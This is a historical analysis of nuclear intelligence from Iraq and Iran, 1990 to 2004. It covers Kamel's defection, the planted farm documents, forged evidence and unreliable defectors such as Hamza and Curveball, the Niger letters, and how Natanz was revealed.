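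Iraq's calutrons and centrifuges were years from producing enough material for a bomb. But Iraq already had highly enriched uranium in research reactor fuel from France and the Soviet Union, which was under safeguards and which the IAEA inspected twice a year. In September 1990 Iraq decided to take this fuel and use the uranium for a bomb.

Engineers would dissolve the used and unused fuel and extract the uranium. They would enrich part of it further in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges and then turn the uranium into metal. The IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996) says that the plan, if successful, could have given Iraq enough material for one low-yield bomb by the end of 1991. Iraqi scientists estimated that they could not have assembled the bomb before the end of 1992.

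The planners ordered the extraction to begin immediately after the IAEA's inspection in November 1990 and to finish before the next one, six months later. This would only have delayed discovery. By the scientists' own estimate, the inspectors would have found the fuel missing in about May 1991, some nineteen months before Iraq would have had a bomb.

The extraction never began. Iraqi officials said they had built and tested the equipment for it by the end of January 1991, but by then allied bombing had damaged the research site at Tuwaitha. The IAEA found no evidence of practical progress on the centrifuge cascade and doubted whether Iraq could have solved the technical problems.

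The admission is credible because it was damaging to Iraq, which was confessing to a plan that broke its safeguards agreement, and because Iraq produced documents in support. Iraq's claim that Kamel had started the project is less reliable, since he was by then the obvious person to blame.

When inspectors returned in May 1991, they found all the fuel, so Iraq appeared to have respected at least that part of its obligations. Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October 1995 that the fuel had survived only because the bombing destroyed the means of processing it. The count was accurate, but inspectors could not tell from it that Iraq had intended to use the fuel.

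In Baghdad, Iraqi officials also confirmed that their centrifuge research had taken place at Rashdiya, on the northern edge of the city. The IAEA had long suspected this, but Iraq had insisted that the work was done at Tuwaitha. The officials handed over a 198-page progress report on bomb design, which covered the missing months and showed that the work had continued until mid-January 1991. The weapons team had issued the report on 10 September 1991, when Iraq was still denying any such work and less than two weeks before inspectors raided the design centre in Baghdad.

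None of this uncovered a surviving nuclear programme. The IAEA learned of no important site it had missed, and it kept to its conclusion that it had found and neutralised the essential parts of the programme. But it did learn how far Iraq had been prepared to go to build a nuclear weapon, and that Iraq had lied about this for four years.

### The boxes at the farm

On 20 August Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support its new statements. As his team was preparing to leave for the airfield, General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, asked him to stop on the way at a farm that Rashid said had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found metal and wooden boxes packed with papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned weapon parts.

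The first inventory came to about 689,000 pages, of which about 80 per cent, or roughly 550,000, concerned the nuclear programme. In the IAEA's *Letter dated 14 December 1995 from the Director General* (1995), Blix put the nuclear papers at "almost a million pages". His figure included papers that Iraq had handed over during the talks, but he did not explain the rest of the increase. The find was less informative than either page count suggests, because the boxes held suppliers' catalogues and extracts from published science as well as technical reports and drawings.

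The papers were most useful for testing what Iraqi officials said. Iraq had claimed, for instance, that it had only calculated the efficiency of an advanced centrifuge with a long rotor. Such a rotor needs bellows, flexible joints that help it pass through the speeds at which it would otherwise shake itself apart. Drawings from the farm showed that the Iraqis had done more than calculate. They then admitted that they had tried to obtain the technology for making bellows and that a consultant had given them three samples.

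Iraq hid these papers for years and then chose which of them the inspectors would see, so they are not seized documents. The files of Kamel's headquarters and of the defence ministry were missing. Barton Gellman, a Washington Post reporter, told Frontline that the biological papers described research but contained nothing about putting the agents into weapons. *Iraq's germ war secrets found at farm* (Cockburn, 1995), in the Independent, reported that the farm documents showed Iraq had loaded biological agents into 191 weapons. But Iraq had already admitted to 166 bombs and 25 warheads, which add up to 191, in talks three days before the inspectors saw the farm, so the figure probably came from those talks. The inspectors had good reason to believe the admissions in the papers, but they could conclude nothing from what was missing.

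### Who put them there

Iraq said that Kamel had hidden the boxes and that the government had only just found them. The inspectors doubted this almost at once. The boxes looked surprisingly clean for a chicken house, and a gardener told an Arabic-speaking member of the team that special forces had brought them on 10 August, as Cockburn reported.

The Iraq Survey Group later pieced together how the boxes reached Kamel's farm. The security services had been moving the nuclear papers around since 1991, and for a time kept some of them in a railway wagon that shuttled between Baghdad and western Iraq. By 1995 the Special Republican Guard, which protected the regime's leaders, had the papers in a safe house near the presidential palace. When Kamel fled, Saddam's son Qusay questioned the colonel who looked after them. The colonel took the boxes to a farm west of Baghdad, where he received an order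 to burn them. His men burned about a quarter of the papers over nearly two days. Then someone had the idea of using the rest to incriminate Kamel, and a convoy took them to his farm overnight. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the lids, as though somebody had thrown dirt over the boxes to make them look old.

Nobody outside Iraq knows what was in the pages Iraq burned. If it burned a quarter of the total, and the 689,000 pages were what remained, it burned about 230,000.

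This account depends largely on captured officials, and the group itself warned that such men tended to blame people who were dead, as Kamel and Qusay both were. The gardener's date is also hard to fit with several days of storage and burning after 8 August. But the inspectors had seen signs of staging in 1995, years before anyone questioned the officials. Iraq very likely planted the papers, even if the date is uncertain.

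Kamel told the inspectors that two of the accusations against him were "jokes": that he was responsible for the failure to disclose the weapons programmes, and that he had hidden the documents at his farm. He was probably right about the farm, but the Iraq Survey Group names him and Qusay as the organisers of the concealment. Iraq's claim that he had deceived his own government is even less believable than his denial of responsibility, because Saddam's guards had been keeping the papers. By then, Iraqi officials had also told UNSCOM that a "high authority" had ordered weapons sites in 1991 to give their important documents to the security organisations.

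### What Kamel told the inspectors

Ekeus, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM questioned Kamel in Amman for about three hours on the evening of 22 August. The record of the meeting, UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), is not a verbatim transcript. Kamel spoke in Arabic, an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court translated, and Smidovich took notes.

Kamel mostly confirmed what the inspectors had already heard in Baghdad about the nuclear programme, and they often supplied the answers themselves. He said the centrifuge work took place in a department of the agriculture ministry, at Al Salih. Zifferero asked whether he meant Rashdiya, and Kamel agreed that it was between the two. He described a calutron site on the river and accepted Zifferero's suggestion that it was Tarmiya. When he mentioned "switches", Zifferero told him he meant spark gaps, a component of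 a bomb's firing system. Ekeus asked whether there had been 25 biological missile warheads, the number Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. These answers are poor corroboration, because a witness who wants to help can say yes without remembering anything.

Kamel did not agree with everything, however. He said that the centrifuges at Rashdiya had used only 20 kilowatts, and he repeated the figure when Zifferero suggested that he meant megawatts. He also offered his own details, saying that engineers had made centrifuges from both special steel and carbon fibre, and that the carbon fibre machines had reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. He said Iraq had named the wrong site for this work to divert attention.

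In the interview, Kamel denied that there had been a crash programme but conceded its central idea. Zifferero told him that Iraq had admitted ordering its scientists to use the reactor fuel for a bomb. "No, not true", Kamel replied, but he added that there had already been a decision to use the French uranium and that the centrifuges had not been ready. He also insisted that the weapons work had been "only studies". Three weeks later Iraq acknowledged that it had been trying to build a bomb, which was more than Kamel had admitted. Since Iraq had accused him of starting the crash programme, he had an obvious reason to play it down.

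Kamel also mentioned a place called Sodash. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of the British investigation into the 2003 war, summarises this as a nuclear project that inspectors did not know about. UNSCOM's note is less clear. In it, Kamel says that people digging at Sodash for a new project had found buried equipment from the old calutron programme.

Kamel was most emphatic that Iraq's weapons were gone. "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed", he said, according to the note, though he added that Iraq had never had nuclear weapons. He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. But Iraq had kept blueprints and microfiches, including some from the nuclear programme, as well as moulds for making missiles, so that it could restart production.

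The inspectors could not easily verify this. Smidovich told Kamel that they had found no traces of the destruction. Iraq had also given them false figures before, such as claiming to have destroyed 89 missiles in 1991 when the true number was 83. The Iraq Survey Group's findings eventually showed that Kamel was broadly right. It concluded that Saddam had ordered him to destroy large quantities of undeclared weapons in July 1991, and that by the mid-1990s Iraq had essentially no militarily significant stocks.

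Hussein Kamel's best new information was about how Iraq hid things. He said that Saddam's special guards were keeping computer disks on the nuclear programme, that Qusay knew where they were, and that staff in the military industries had orders to take documents home. The group's later findings fit all of this. Qusay had dealt with the keeper of the nuclear papers, and in 1996 Iraq made its weapons scientists promise to hand over any documents in their houses.

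Kamel said more to foreigners than the note records. A journalist told Frontline that Kamel also spoke to Western intelligence agencies. Cockburn reported that Kamel claimed Iraq had been within months of developing a nuclear device. UN officials did not believe this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with his statement in the interview that Iraq never came close to testing one.

### An offer in A. Q. Khan's name

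One of the papers from the farm was a memo concerning Pakistan's nuclear secrets. In it, on 6 October 1990, about a month after the crash programme began, Iraq's intelligence service told Petrochemical-3 about a man who claimed to represent Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's centrifuge programme. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) describes the memo and related papers.

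The go-between said Khan would provide plans for a nuclear weapon and help Iraq enrich uranium and build the bomb. Khan would also obtain materials from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. The price appears to have been $5 million in advance, plus a 10 per cent commission on purchases. Khan could not come in person because of the crisis over Kuwait, so the go-between suggested the Iraqis meet an intermediary in Greece. The Iraqi intelligence officers thought the motive was money.

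The nuclear scientists feared a sting and advised the intelligence service to ask for a sample. Former leaders of the programme later told inspectors that no sample arrived. Pakistan and Khan firmly denied making any offer, and the IAEA had not settled the question when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Iraq said that it had not followed up any outside offer apart from the centrifuge help it had declared, according to the Federation of American Scientists' digest of inspection reports, *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*.

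The offer looked much more plausible in early 2004, after Khan reportedly told Pakistani investigators that he had supplied nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Libya reportedly admitted to having information on weapon design. The memo had described the same kind of business more than thirteen years earlier. Albright and Hinderstein still rightly treated the offer as a possibility that needed investigating. A genuine Iraqi memo can prove that somebody made the offer in Khan's name, but the man could have been a swindler or a foreign agent, as the Iraqi scientists suspected. The later discoveries make it more likely that he worked for Khan, but don't prove it.

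### Return to Baghdad

UNSCOM (1995) reported in December that without the admissions Iraq made after Kamel defected in August, it would have needed much longer to settle the same questions. Saddam had hoped that handing over the papers would win him favour, but according to the Iraq Survey Group it destroyed confidence in anything Iraq declared afterwards. UNSCOM began searching for documents as well as weapons, and in places connected with the most senior people in the regime. Iraq came to associate cooperation with closer scrutiny and longer sanctions.

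Kamel grew unhappy in Jordan, and in February 1996 he returned to Iraq with his brother and their families, supposedly after Saddam promised a pardon. The authorities put the two brothers under house arrest, and within days their wives, who were Saddam's daughters, divorced them. Ali Hassan al-Majid, a senior official from the same family, then came to the house with other relatives to avenge the family's honour. Kamel, his brother, their father, their sister and her children died in the shooting that followed. Saddam publicly approved of the killings but claimed he would have stopped them if he had known.

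The IAEA was still working through the farm papers that August and could no longer ask Kamel about them. According to the FAS digest, Iraq was still telling the agency two years after his death that he had acted without his government's knowledge.

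## Defectors and forged papers that misled, 1995 to 2004

During the interview in Amman, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA showed Hussein Kamel the first page of a fax that looked like an official Iraqi letter addressed to him. According to UNSCOM's note, Kamel said it was false and full of mistakes, and guessed that a foreign intelligence service, possibly Egypt's, had written it. Zifferero replied that the IAEA had also concluded it was a fake. When Zifferero then mentioned Khidir Hamza, a scientist connected with the page, Kamel called Hamza "a professional liar" who had been useless at his work and always wanted promotion.

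Seven years later Hamza told the US Senate that Iraq was close to having a bomb. Defectors and documents had helped expose Iraq's real nuclear programme in 1991, but before the American-led invasion of March 2003 they supplied much of the false evidence that Iraq still had such weapons or was rebuilding them.

### The papers sent to the Sunday Times

The page shown to Kamel probably came from papers sent anonymously to the Sunday Times in late February 1995. On 2 April the newspaper reported that Hamza had vanished in Greece while trying to reveal a secret weapons programme, and suggested that Iraqi agents had killed him. But Hamza was alive in Libya. He had never been to Greece or contacted the newspaper, according to a note to his interview with Daniel Pipes (2001), an American commentator on the Middle East. Unlike in 1986, when it spent weeks questioning Vanunu, the newspaper had no witness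 to question.

The papers included two one-page letters, supposedly from April and May 1994, which suggested that Iraq had restarted its bomb programme. The IAEA received copies on 4 April. Block (1995) reported in *Iraq 'defying UN nuclear weapon ban'* that the agency's spokesman said it could neither dismiss the letters out of hand nor vouch for them. A month later the agency obtained three more documents from the same origin, which a journalist in another country had received.

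The IAEA could check the papers against files its inspectors had seized in Baghdad in 1991. It also interviewed Iraqis and took environmental samples. The UN Security Council's *Note du Secrétaire général* (1995) gives its findings. The technical terms did not match Iraqi usage, and the layout looked like a poor adaptation of genuine Iraqi papers. Experts from nuclear-armed states found some of the science implausible. The papers also contained gross errors in people's names, titles and qualifications. On 17 July the agency reported that the documents were not authentic and that it had found no credible evidence of the work they described.

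The IAEA had already rejected the papers by the time Zifferero showed Kamel the page in August. Kamel's answer added little to the case against them, but it made him slightly more credible, since a defector who wanted to please his questioners might have said the page was real.

The newspaper's story circulated for more than three months before the IAEA gave its verdict. British officials had doubts much sooner but kept them private. Hughes's *Fake news from the heart of the Establishment* quotes an American embassy telegram of April 1995 in which a Foreign Office official mentioned signs that the papers might be forged or altered, and thought it best to say nothing publicly for the moment. The official added that the reports had been "effective in sowing doubts" at the IAEA about Iraq's intentions. Hughes concludes that the Foreign Office knew the story was dubious. The telegram supports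 a milder reading, because the official still called the story plausible, but it shows that officials who might have corrected the story saw an advantage in not doing so.

Nobody has established who forged the papers. Hamza suspected that the CIA had planted them to make him get in touch, which he eventually did, but he offered no proof.

### What Hamza knew and what he claimed

Hamza was an insider. He trained as a physicist in the United States, joined Iraq's nuclear effort in the early 1970s and headed its work on weapon design for part of the 1980s, according to O'Neill (2001), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*. He moved to a university shortly before the Gulf War and left Iraq in 1994. Anything he said about Iraq's later nuclear work had to come from other people.

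On 31 July 2002 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that Iraq had a workable bomb design and had nearly finished setting up an enrichment programme, as the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Warns of Iraq's Nuclear Gains* (2002) reported. Citing German intelligence, he said Iraq had more than ten tons of uranium and a ton of slightly enriched uranium, enough for three weapons by 2005.

Norman Dombey, a physicist, examined this claim in the London Review of Books in October 2002. A bomb needs about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and natural uranium contains roughly one part of it in 140. So one bomb requires at least

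25 kg × 140 = 3,500 kg

of natural uranium, and about eleven tons would be enough for three. The sum is right, but it assumes that a plant could extract every atom of uranium-235, and Iraq had no plant. Inspectors had known about the uranium for years. Some listeners missed the distinction between having uranium and being able to enrich it. Four days after the hearing, the Bishop of Oxford wrote in the Observer that Congress had heard that Saddam had enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs.

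Hamza's forecasts also became more alarming. In 2001 he said in print that Iraq had no bomb material and would need two or three years to get it. In July 2002 he told the Senate that Iraq could have three weapons by 2005. In mid-September he told The Times that it could have them within months, and soon afterwards he wrote in the Sunday Mirror that Saddam probably had hundreds of small centrifuges hidden around Iraq. Dombey pointed out that Hamza had not mentioned these centrifuges to the Senate, had not worked on centrifuges and had been out of Iraq for eight years. Iraq would have needed about a thousand centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a year, and they would have had to be connected in a cascade rather than scattered around the country.

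Dombey attributed the change to Hamza's American sponsors, who he said wanted more urgency because a report on 9 September by the International Institute for Strategic Studies had found that nuclear weapons were the weapons Iraq was furthest from obtaining. The timing fits, but Dombey gave no direct evidence that anyone instructed Hamza, who may not have needed instruction. American officials had turned Hamza away in 1994, when he said Iraq still had major weapons sites, and took him in after Kamel's defection made that view respectable. In September 2002, three days after The Times published its interview with him, he testified at the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Iraq's Weapons Mass Destruction Program and Technology Exports* (2002).

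He also made his claims hard to disprove. He told senators that the bomb designers now worked under cover of civilian contracts, and that the computer they had used was in a hospital on the outskirts of Baghdad. If he was right, inspectors who visited would see ordinary civilian work, and their finding nothing would not be evidence that the programme had ended.

Hamza's earlier testimony has a reasonable defence. O'Neill, whose colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security worked with Hamza from 1997 to 1999, recorded useful details of how Iraq gathered information in the 1980s. For example, students photocopied reports in foreign libraries, and Iraqi officials attended a 1989 conference in Oregon to learn about explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze a bomb's core. Hamza could also be sceptical. In 2001 he told Pipes that a Sunday Times report of a secret Iraqi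 nuclear test in 1989 was "a bunch of lies", and said that exiles told such stories to make a name for themselves and win asylum.

Kamel's insult is weak evidence against Hamza, since Kamel had been his superior and had lied about much else. More importantly, most of what Hamza said in 2002 concerned events after he left. Anyone could have checked this by asking when he had last been in a position to know about each claim. Dombey did so in print, but only after Hamza had testified to two congressional committees and newspapers had repeated his claims as a former programme director's inside knowledge.

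### Half of Kamel's testimony

Kamel had been dead for more than six years when American leaders began citing him in the case for war. On 26 August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said that Saddam had resumed trying to acquire nuclear weapons, and that defectors, including Saddam's son-in-law, had given first-hand testimony of this. But Kamel had told Zifferero in the Amman interview that no nuclear work was continuing.

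President Bush referred to Kamel on 7 October 2002, Secretary of State Colin Powell on 5 February 2003 and Prime Minister Tony Blair later that month, according to Democracy Now!'s *Top Iraqi Defector Says Iraq Destroyed Its Wmds* (2003). Bush and Powell were more careful than Cheney. They described the quantities of anthrax and nerve agent that Iraq had in fact admitted, after Kamel fled, to making. But they did not mention that Kamel had also said Iraq had destroyed its weapons, so the old production figures sounded like current stocks.

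The statement had stayed unpublished for seven and a half years. Newsweek obtained the note of the interview and reported it in late February 2003, saying that the inspectors had kept it quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. That was a sensible tactic in 1995, but it left the public unable to check what politicians said about Kamel in 2002. Bill Harlow, the CIA's spokesman, told Reuters that Newsweek's report was "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". UNSCOM's note soon became public and showed that Newsweek had described the inspectors' interview correctly. Newsweek also said that Kamel had told the CIA and British intelligence the same thing, which the note can neither confirm nor refute.

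Rolf Ekeus, who had led the interview, gave a more qualified account in the Los Angeles Times' *Regime's Priority Was Blueprints, Not Arsenal, Defector Told U.N.*, published soon after the invasion. He said that many weapons had not been destroyed at the time, although Kamel may have believed what he said. He also said he would not be surprised if American troops never found any weapons, because the Iraqis had concentrated on keeping the knowledge needed to make them. His account is consistent with the Iraq Survey Group's later finding that Kamel was broadly right, since inspectors themselves destroyed much of the arsenal in the early 1990s.

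Kamel's statement did not prove that Iraq was disarmed in 2003, because he was describing the situation in 1995 and had helped to run the concealment. Officials could have published his statement and explained their doubts. Instead, they relied on him as an authority on what Iraq had made and left out his claim that it had been destroyed.

### Curveball

The best-documented failure of this period concerned biological weapons. In late 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological agents in factories mounted on lorries, and that he had seen a 1998 accident that killed twelve people. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. Powell presented his story to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 as an eyewitness account.

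A presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in March 2005 that virtually all of the evidence for the mobile factories came from this one man, and that he had made it up. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, saying that he disliked Americans. Instead it passed on summaries, which the Pentagon's human intelligence service turned into about a hundred reports for analysts, all based on his word. The Pentagon service did not try to check his honesty because it thought its job was only to pass the material on.

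Straightforward checks would have caught him. The commission found that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started on the mobile factories. Photographs also showed a wall across the route he said the lorries had used at one site, but some analysts supposed that Iraq had built it to deceive them.

Several people raised doubts. The only American official to meet Curveball before the war was a Pentagon doctor working with the CIA, who saw him in May 2000. The doctor thought Curveball had a hangover, and was surprised that he spoke good English, since the Germans had said he spoke none. In the autumn of 2002 a German officer warned the head of the CIA's European division that Curveball might be a fabricator. The division pressed the concern inside the agency, but the CIA's weapons analysts defended their source, and CIA director George Tenet later said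 that nobody had given him the warning.

The doctor objected again just before Powell's speech. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry, a CIA official replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". The official was probably right about the war, but with that attitude even a sound objection would have no effect.

The CIA had also believed that other sources supported Curveball. One was a former Iraqi major whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, had introduced to American officials. The Pentagon's intelligence agency had warned in May 2002 that the major was unreliable but never withdrew his report, and Powell cited him too. The CIA didn't question Curveball directly until March 2004, and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.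 He had also been asking for asylum, which gave him another reason to say that he knew something important.

### The Niger letters

Niger, in West Africa, mines uranium and had sold some to Iraq in the early 1980s. Between October 2001 and March 2002 a foreign intelligence service, which press reports identify as Italy's, sent the CIA three reports of a new deal for up to 500 tons a year. One contained the purported text of the agreement. The 2005 commission found that errors in this text also appeared in a set of forged letters, so all three reports had come from the same forgeries.

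In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the letters themselves to the American embassy in Rome. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau suspected a forgery almost immediately. Another paper in the packet described an absurd military alliance between Iraq, Iran and other states, and had an odd stamp similar to the one on the letters. According to the Senate inquiry, the CIA received copies that month but did not examine them closely, because it already had the Italian reports and thought the letters added little.

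The CIA had nevertheless persuaded the White House to remove a uranium claim from Bush's speech of 7 October. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush attributed the claim to the British government, an attribution that was easier to verify than the claim itself. Britain's dossier of September 2002 had said that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa.

The United States gave the letters to the IAEA in early February, and on 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they were not authentic. The agency had compared their "form, format, contents and signature" with other correspondence, according to Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009). One letter, dated October 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency took only a month to conclude this, but the invasion began less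 than two weeks later. ElBaradei also reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear activities at the sites inspected, as the Iraq Inquiry records.

The forgers' identity remains uncertain. Truthdig's *'Forgers' of Niger Uranium Contract Named* relays a Sunday Times report that blamed two employees of Niger's embassy in Rome, but the allegation came from unnamed NATO sources.

Britain said it had separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and an official British review in 2004 judged its claim well founded. The visit did take place. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the former head of Iraq's bomb programme, told the Iraq Survey Group that an Iraqi ambassador had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. He said the only other contact was a request from Niger to buy oil for cash, and the group found an unsigned contract from June 2001 that seemed to support him. Jafar had reason to play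 down any wrongdoing, but the group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It did find a May 2001 report from Iraq's embassy in Nairobi about a Ugandan businessman who had offered to sell uranium. The embassy had turned him down, citing sanctions.

The public debate also exaggerated what a purchase would have meant. Iraq had already bought about 486 tons of uranium concentrate in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A new secret purchase would have been evidence of what Saddam intended, but Iraq's main obstacle was that it could not enrich the uranium it had.

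### What the Iraq Survey Group found

*Nuclear*, a volume of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that Iraq had made no concerted effort to restart it. To resume, Iraq would have had to redevelop its centrifuges, build thousands of them and produce tons of uranium gas to feed them. Its ability to restart the programme had declined steadily.

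The group also found facts that help explain why the false claims seemed believable. From 1992 Iraq had moved many of its nuclear scientists into military industry, where their work preserved some of their skills, and had stopped them from leaving the country. Two scientists had kept documents and components from the old enrichment programmes. Senior Iraqis assumed that Saddam would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended.

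Dombey (2004), in *Not Iran, Not North Korea, Not Libya, but Pakistan*, recalls a senior official telling a British Foreign Office meeting in March 2002 that Iraq had reassembled its nuclear scientists and was rebuilding its weapons programme. Hamza had said much the same. Both were partly right about the scientists, and Hamza had good reason to insist that destroying equipment would not destroy their knowledge. But neither had shown that the scientists were working on a bomb. David Kay, who had led the 1991 search for documents in Baghdad and was the Iraq Survey Group's first head, told the Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong", and he included himself.

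## Natanz in 2002: what the exiles announced and who already knew

On 14 August 2002, an Iranian exile group held a press conference in Washington. Its main claim, that Iran was secretly building two large nuclear plants near the towns of Natanz and Arak, was true. American intelligence agencies very probably knew about both sites already and had told the IAEA where they were, though many accounts credit the group with discovering them.

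The group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, is the political front of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, or People's Mojahedin, an armed movement that had fought Iran's government from bases in Saddam Hussein's Iraq. The United States listed the Mojahedin as a terrorist organisation until 2012. After the invasion of Iraq, American troops held some 3,800 of its fighters there in protective custody, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One-on-one with Iran's opposition*. The group wanted to bring down the Iranian government and to win over Western governments that distrusted it. A story about a secret nuclear plant would help with both as long as people believed it, whether or not it was true.

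### What the group announced

The Council's American spokesman gave the details in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002). He placed the Natanz site on the old road from Kashan, opposite a village he named, and said Iran was disguising it as a project to hold back the desert. He named two construction firms, which he said had started work two years earlier. He also gave the Tehran street address of a front company, Kala-Electric, and the name of its director. He said the secrecy had caused a row with the governor's office in Kashan, which could not find out what the project was.

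Jafarzadeh said Iran had been building a heavy water plant at Arak since 1996. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and some reactors use it to slow down neutrons. These reactors can run on natural uranium, so a country that has one can make plutonium without enriching uranium.

The group was right about Arak but wrong, or at best vague, about what Natanz was for. The published remarks do not give its purpose, but Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported the next day that the Council's officials had called it a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. On 1 December, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) still described Natanz as a site for producing reactor fuel. By then the Council had learned details of the buildings, including two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, eight metres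 underground and protected by thick concrete.

A fuel factory only turns uranium into pellets and rods for a reactor, so it cannot make bomb material. "Fuel production" could loosely include enriching the uranium first, but the group was accusing Iran of building a bomb and had a strong reason to say "enrichment" if it knew the word applied.

Jafarzadeh made many other claims that day. He said that Iran could test a nuclear device within several years and that it led the region in producing and storing biological weapons. He named two Russians and a Ukrainian whom he said Iran had hired. He gave no evidence for any of this, and Iran has never tested a nuclear device. Listeners could not tell from his manner which claims were sound, but he had given directions to Natanz and Arak, so others could check those sites.

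The Institute for Science and International Security, or ISIS (2002), used the Council's directions to find the Arak and Natanz sites and buy commercial satellite images of them, which CNN reported on 12 December. ISIS concluded that Arak appeared to be a heavy water plant. It thought Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel factory and might be an enrichment plant, most likely one using centrifuges. It based this on the buildings and on unnamed "other sources", so the photographs alone may not have been enough.

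Natanz was easier to recognise than most centrifuge plants would be, because it was very large and still under construction. Iran planned to put more than 50,000 centrifuges in the plant's main halls, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003).

### The evidence that Washington already knew

On 23 December 2002 Mark Hibbs published an article in the trade journal NuclearFuel that undercut the exiles' claim to a discovery. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post by the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis on the blog Arms Control Wonk, quotes it at length. Western officials told Hibbs that for about a year American analysts had been increasingly confident that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Their evidence came from reconnaissance images and from information about Iran's purchases. About six months before the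 article, the United States had given the IAEA some of its findings, including the exact coordinates of both sites, and a few people at the agency had begun studying commercial satellite photographs.

That puts the briefing around late June, about seven weeks before the press conference. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put it in the second half of May, nearly three months before the press conference. Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, so he was in a position to know, but he and Nima Gerami write only that the briefing "reportedly" took place.

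Hibbs's sources were anonymous, and American officials had an obvious interest in showing that exiles had not beaten them to a discovery. The best support for his account comes from Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, who according to Lewis confirmed the six-month interval to the Associated Press that December. ElBaradei did not share the Americans' motive, and if anything the admission was awkward for him, because people could ask what his agency had been doing since the summer. The Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003) records his better-known comment of 13 December, "This is not a surprise to us". That comment is much weaker evidence, because by then anybody who had followed the August press conference could have said the same.

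The statement by George Tenet, the CIA director, is also of limited use. In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a speech at Georgetown University, he said it was "flat wrong" that reports from the Iranian opposition "last year" had surprised his agencies. He spoke in February 2004, so "last year" was 2003, but the group had announced Natanz in 2002. He may have misspoken, or he may have meant the group's later claims. He was also defending the CIA's record after its failure in Iraq and offered no details about Iran. In 2005 unnamed officials told Newsweek that all of the Mojahedin's major revelations had already reached American policymakers in secret reports from other sources.

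Together, these statements make it very likely that both the United States and inspectors knew of Natanz before the press conference. The public learned of the site in August 2002 and of its likely purpose in December. How much American analysts knew, and how early, will remain uncertain until the government releases the documents.

### Urs Tinner and the Khan network

Lewis thought he had found one reason American officials would not explain how they knew. A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had supplied Iran's centrifuge programme, and its members included the Swiss engineer Urs Tinner. Lewis cites *The One Percent Doctrine*, a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind, for the claim that American intelligence recruited Tinner as an agent in the 1990s and left him in the network to identify Khan's customers. If that is right, the United States knew that Iran was secretly buying centrifuge technology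 well before it found the building at Natanz.

The argument depends on when Urs Tinner changed sides, and the sources disagree. Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* relays a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that the CIA recruited him in 2000, that he later brought in his father and brother, and that their information helped to expose Iran's work. But his father, Friedrich, told a Swiss court in 2012 that it was he who first made contact with the CIA. The family's contract with a CIA front company was dated 18 June 2003, ten months after the press conference. Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, write in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* that Friedrich's answers made it seem that the family's work for the CIA had begun only in 2003, and that Urs did not contradict him.

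That testimony doesn't settle the matter, because the family refused to discuss much of what they had done for the CIA. But the three admitted knowingly helping Libya's bomb programme until June 2003, and Urs could have defended himself better if he had been an American agent for part of that time, so his silence counts slightly in favour of the later date. ISIS warned in *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report* that people often exaggerate the family's role. The operation Tinner himself described concerned Libya. He told Swiss television that he had tipped off the Americans about a shipment of centrifuge parts seized in Italy in 2003, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009).

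Even an early recruitment would not explain how the Americans found Natanz. A man working for Iran's suppliers might know what Iran had bought but not where it planned to install the machines. His reports could have led analysts to look for a centrifuge plant, but Hibbs's account of images and purchasing records explains the discovery without him.

### Where the exiles got their information

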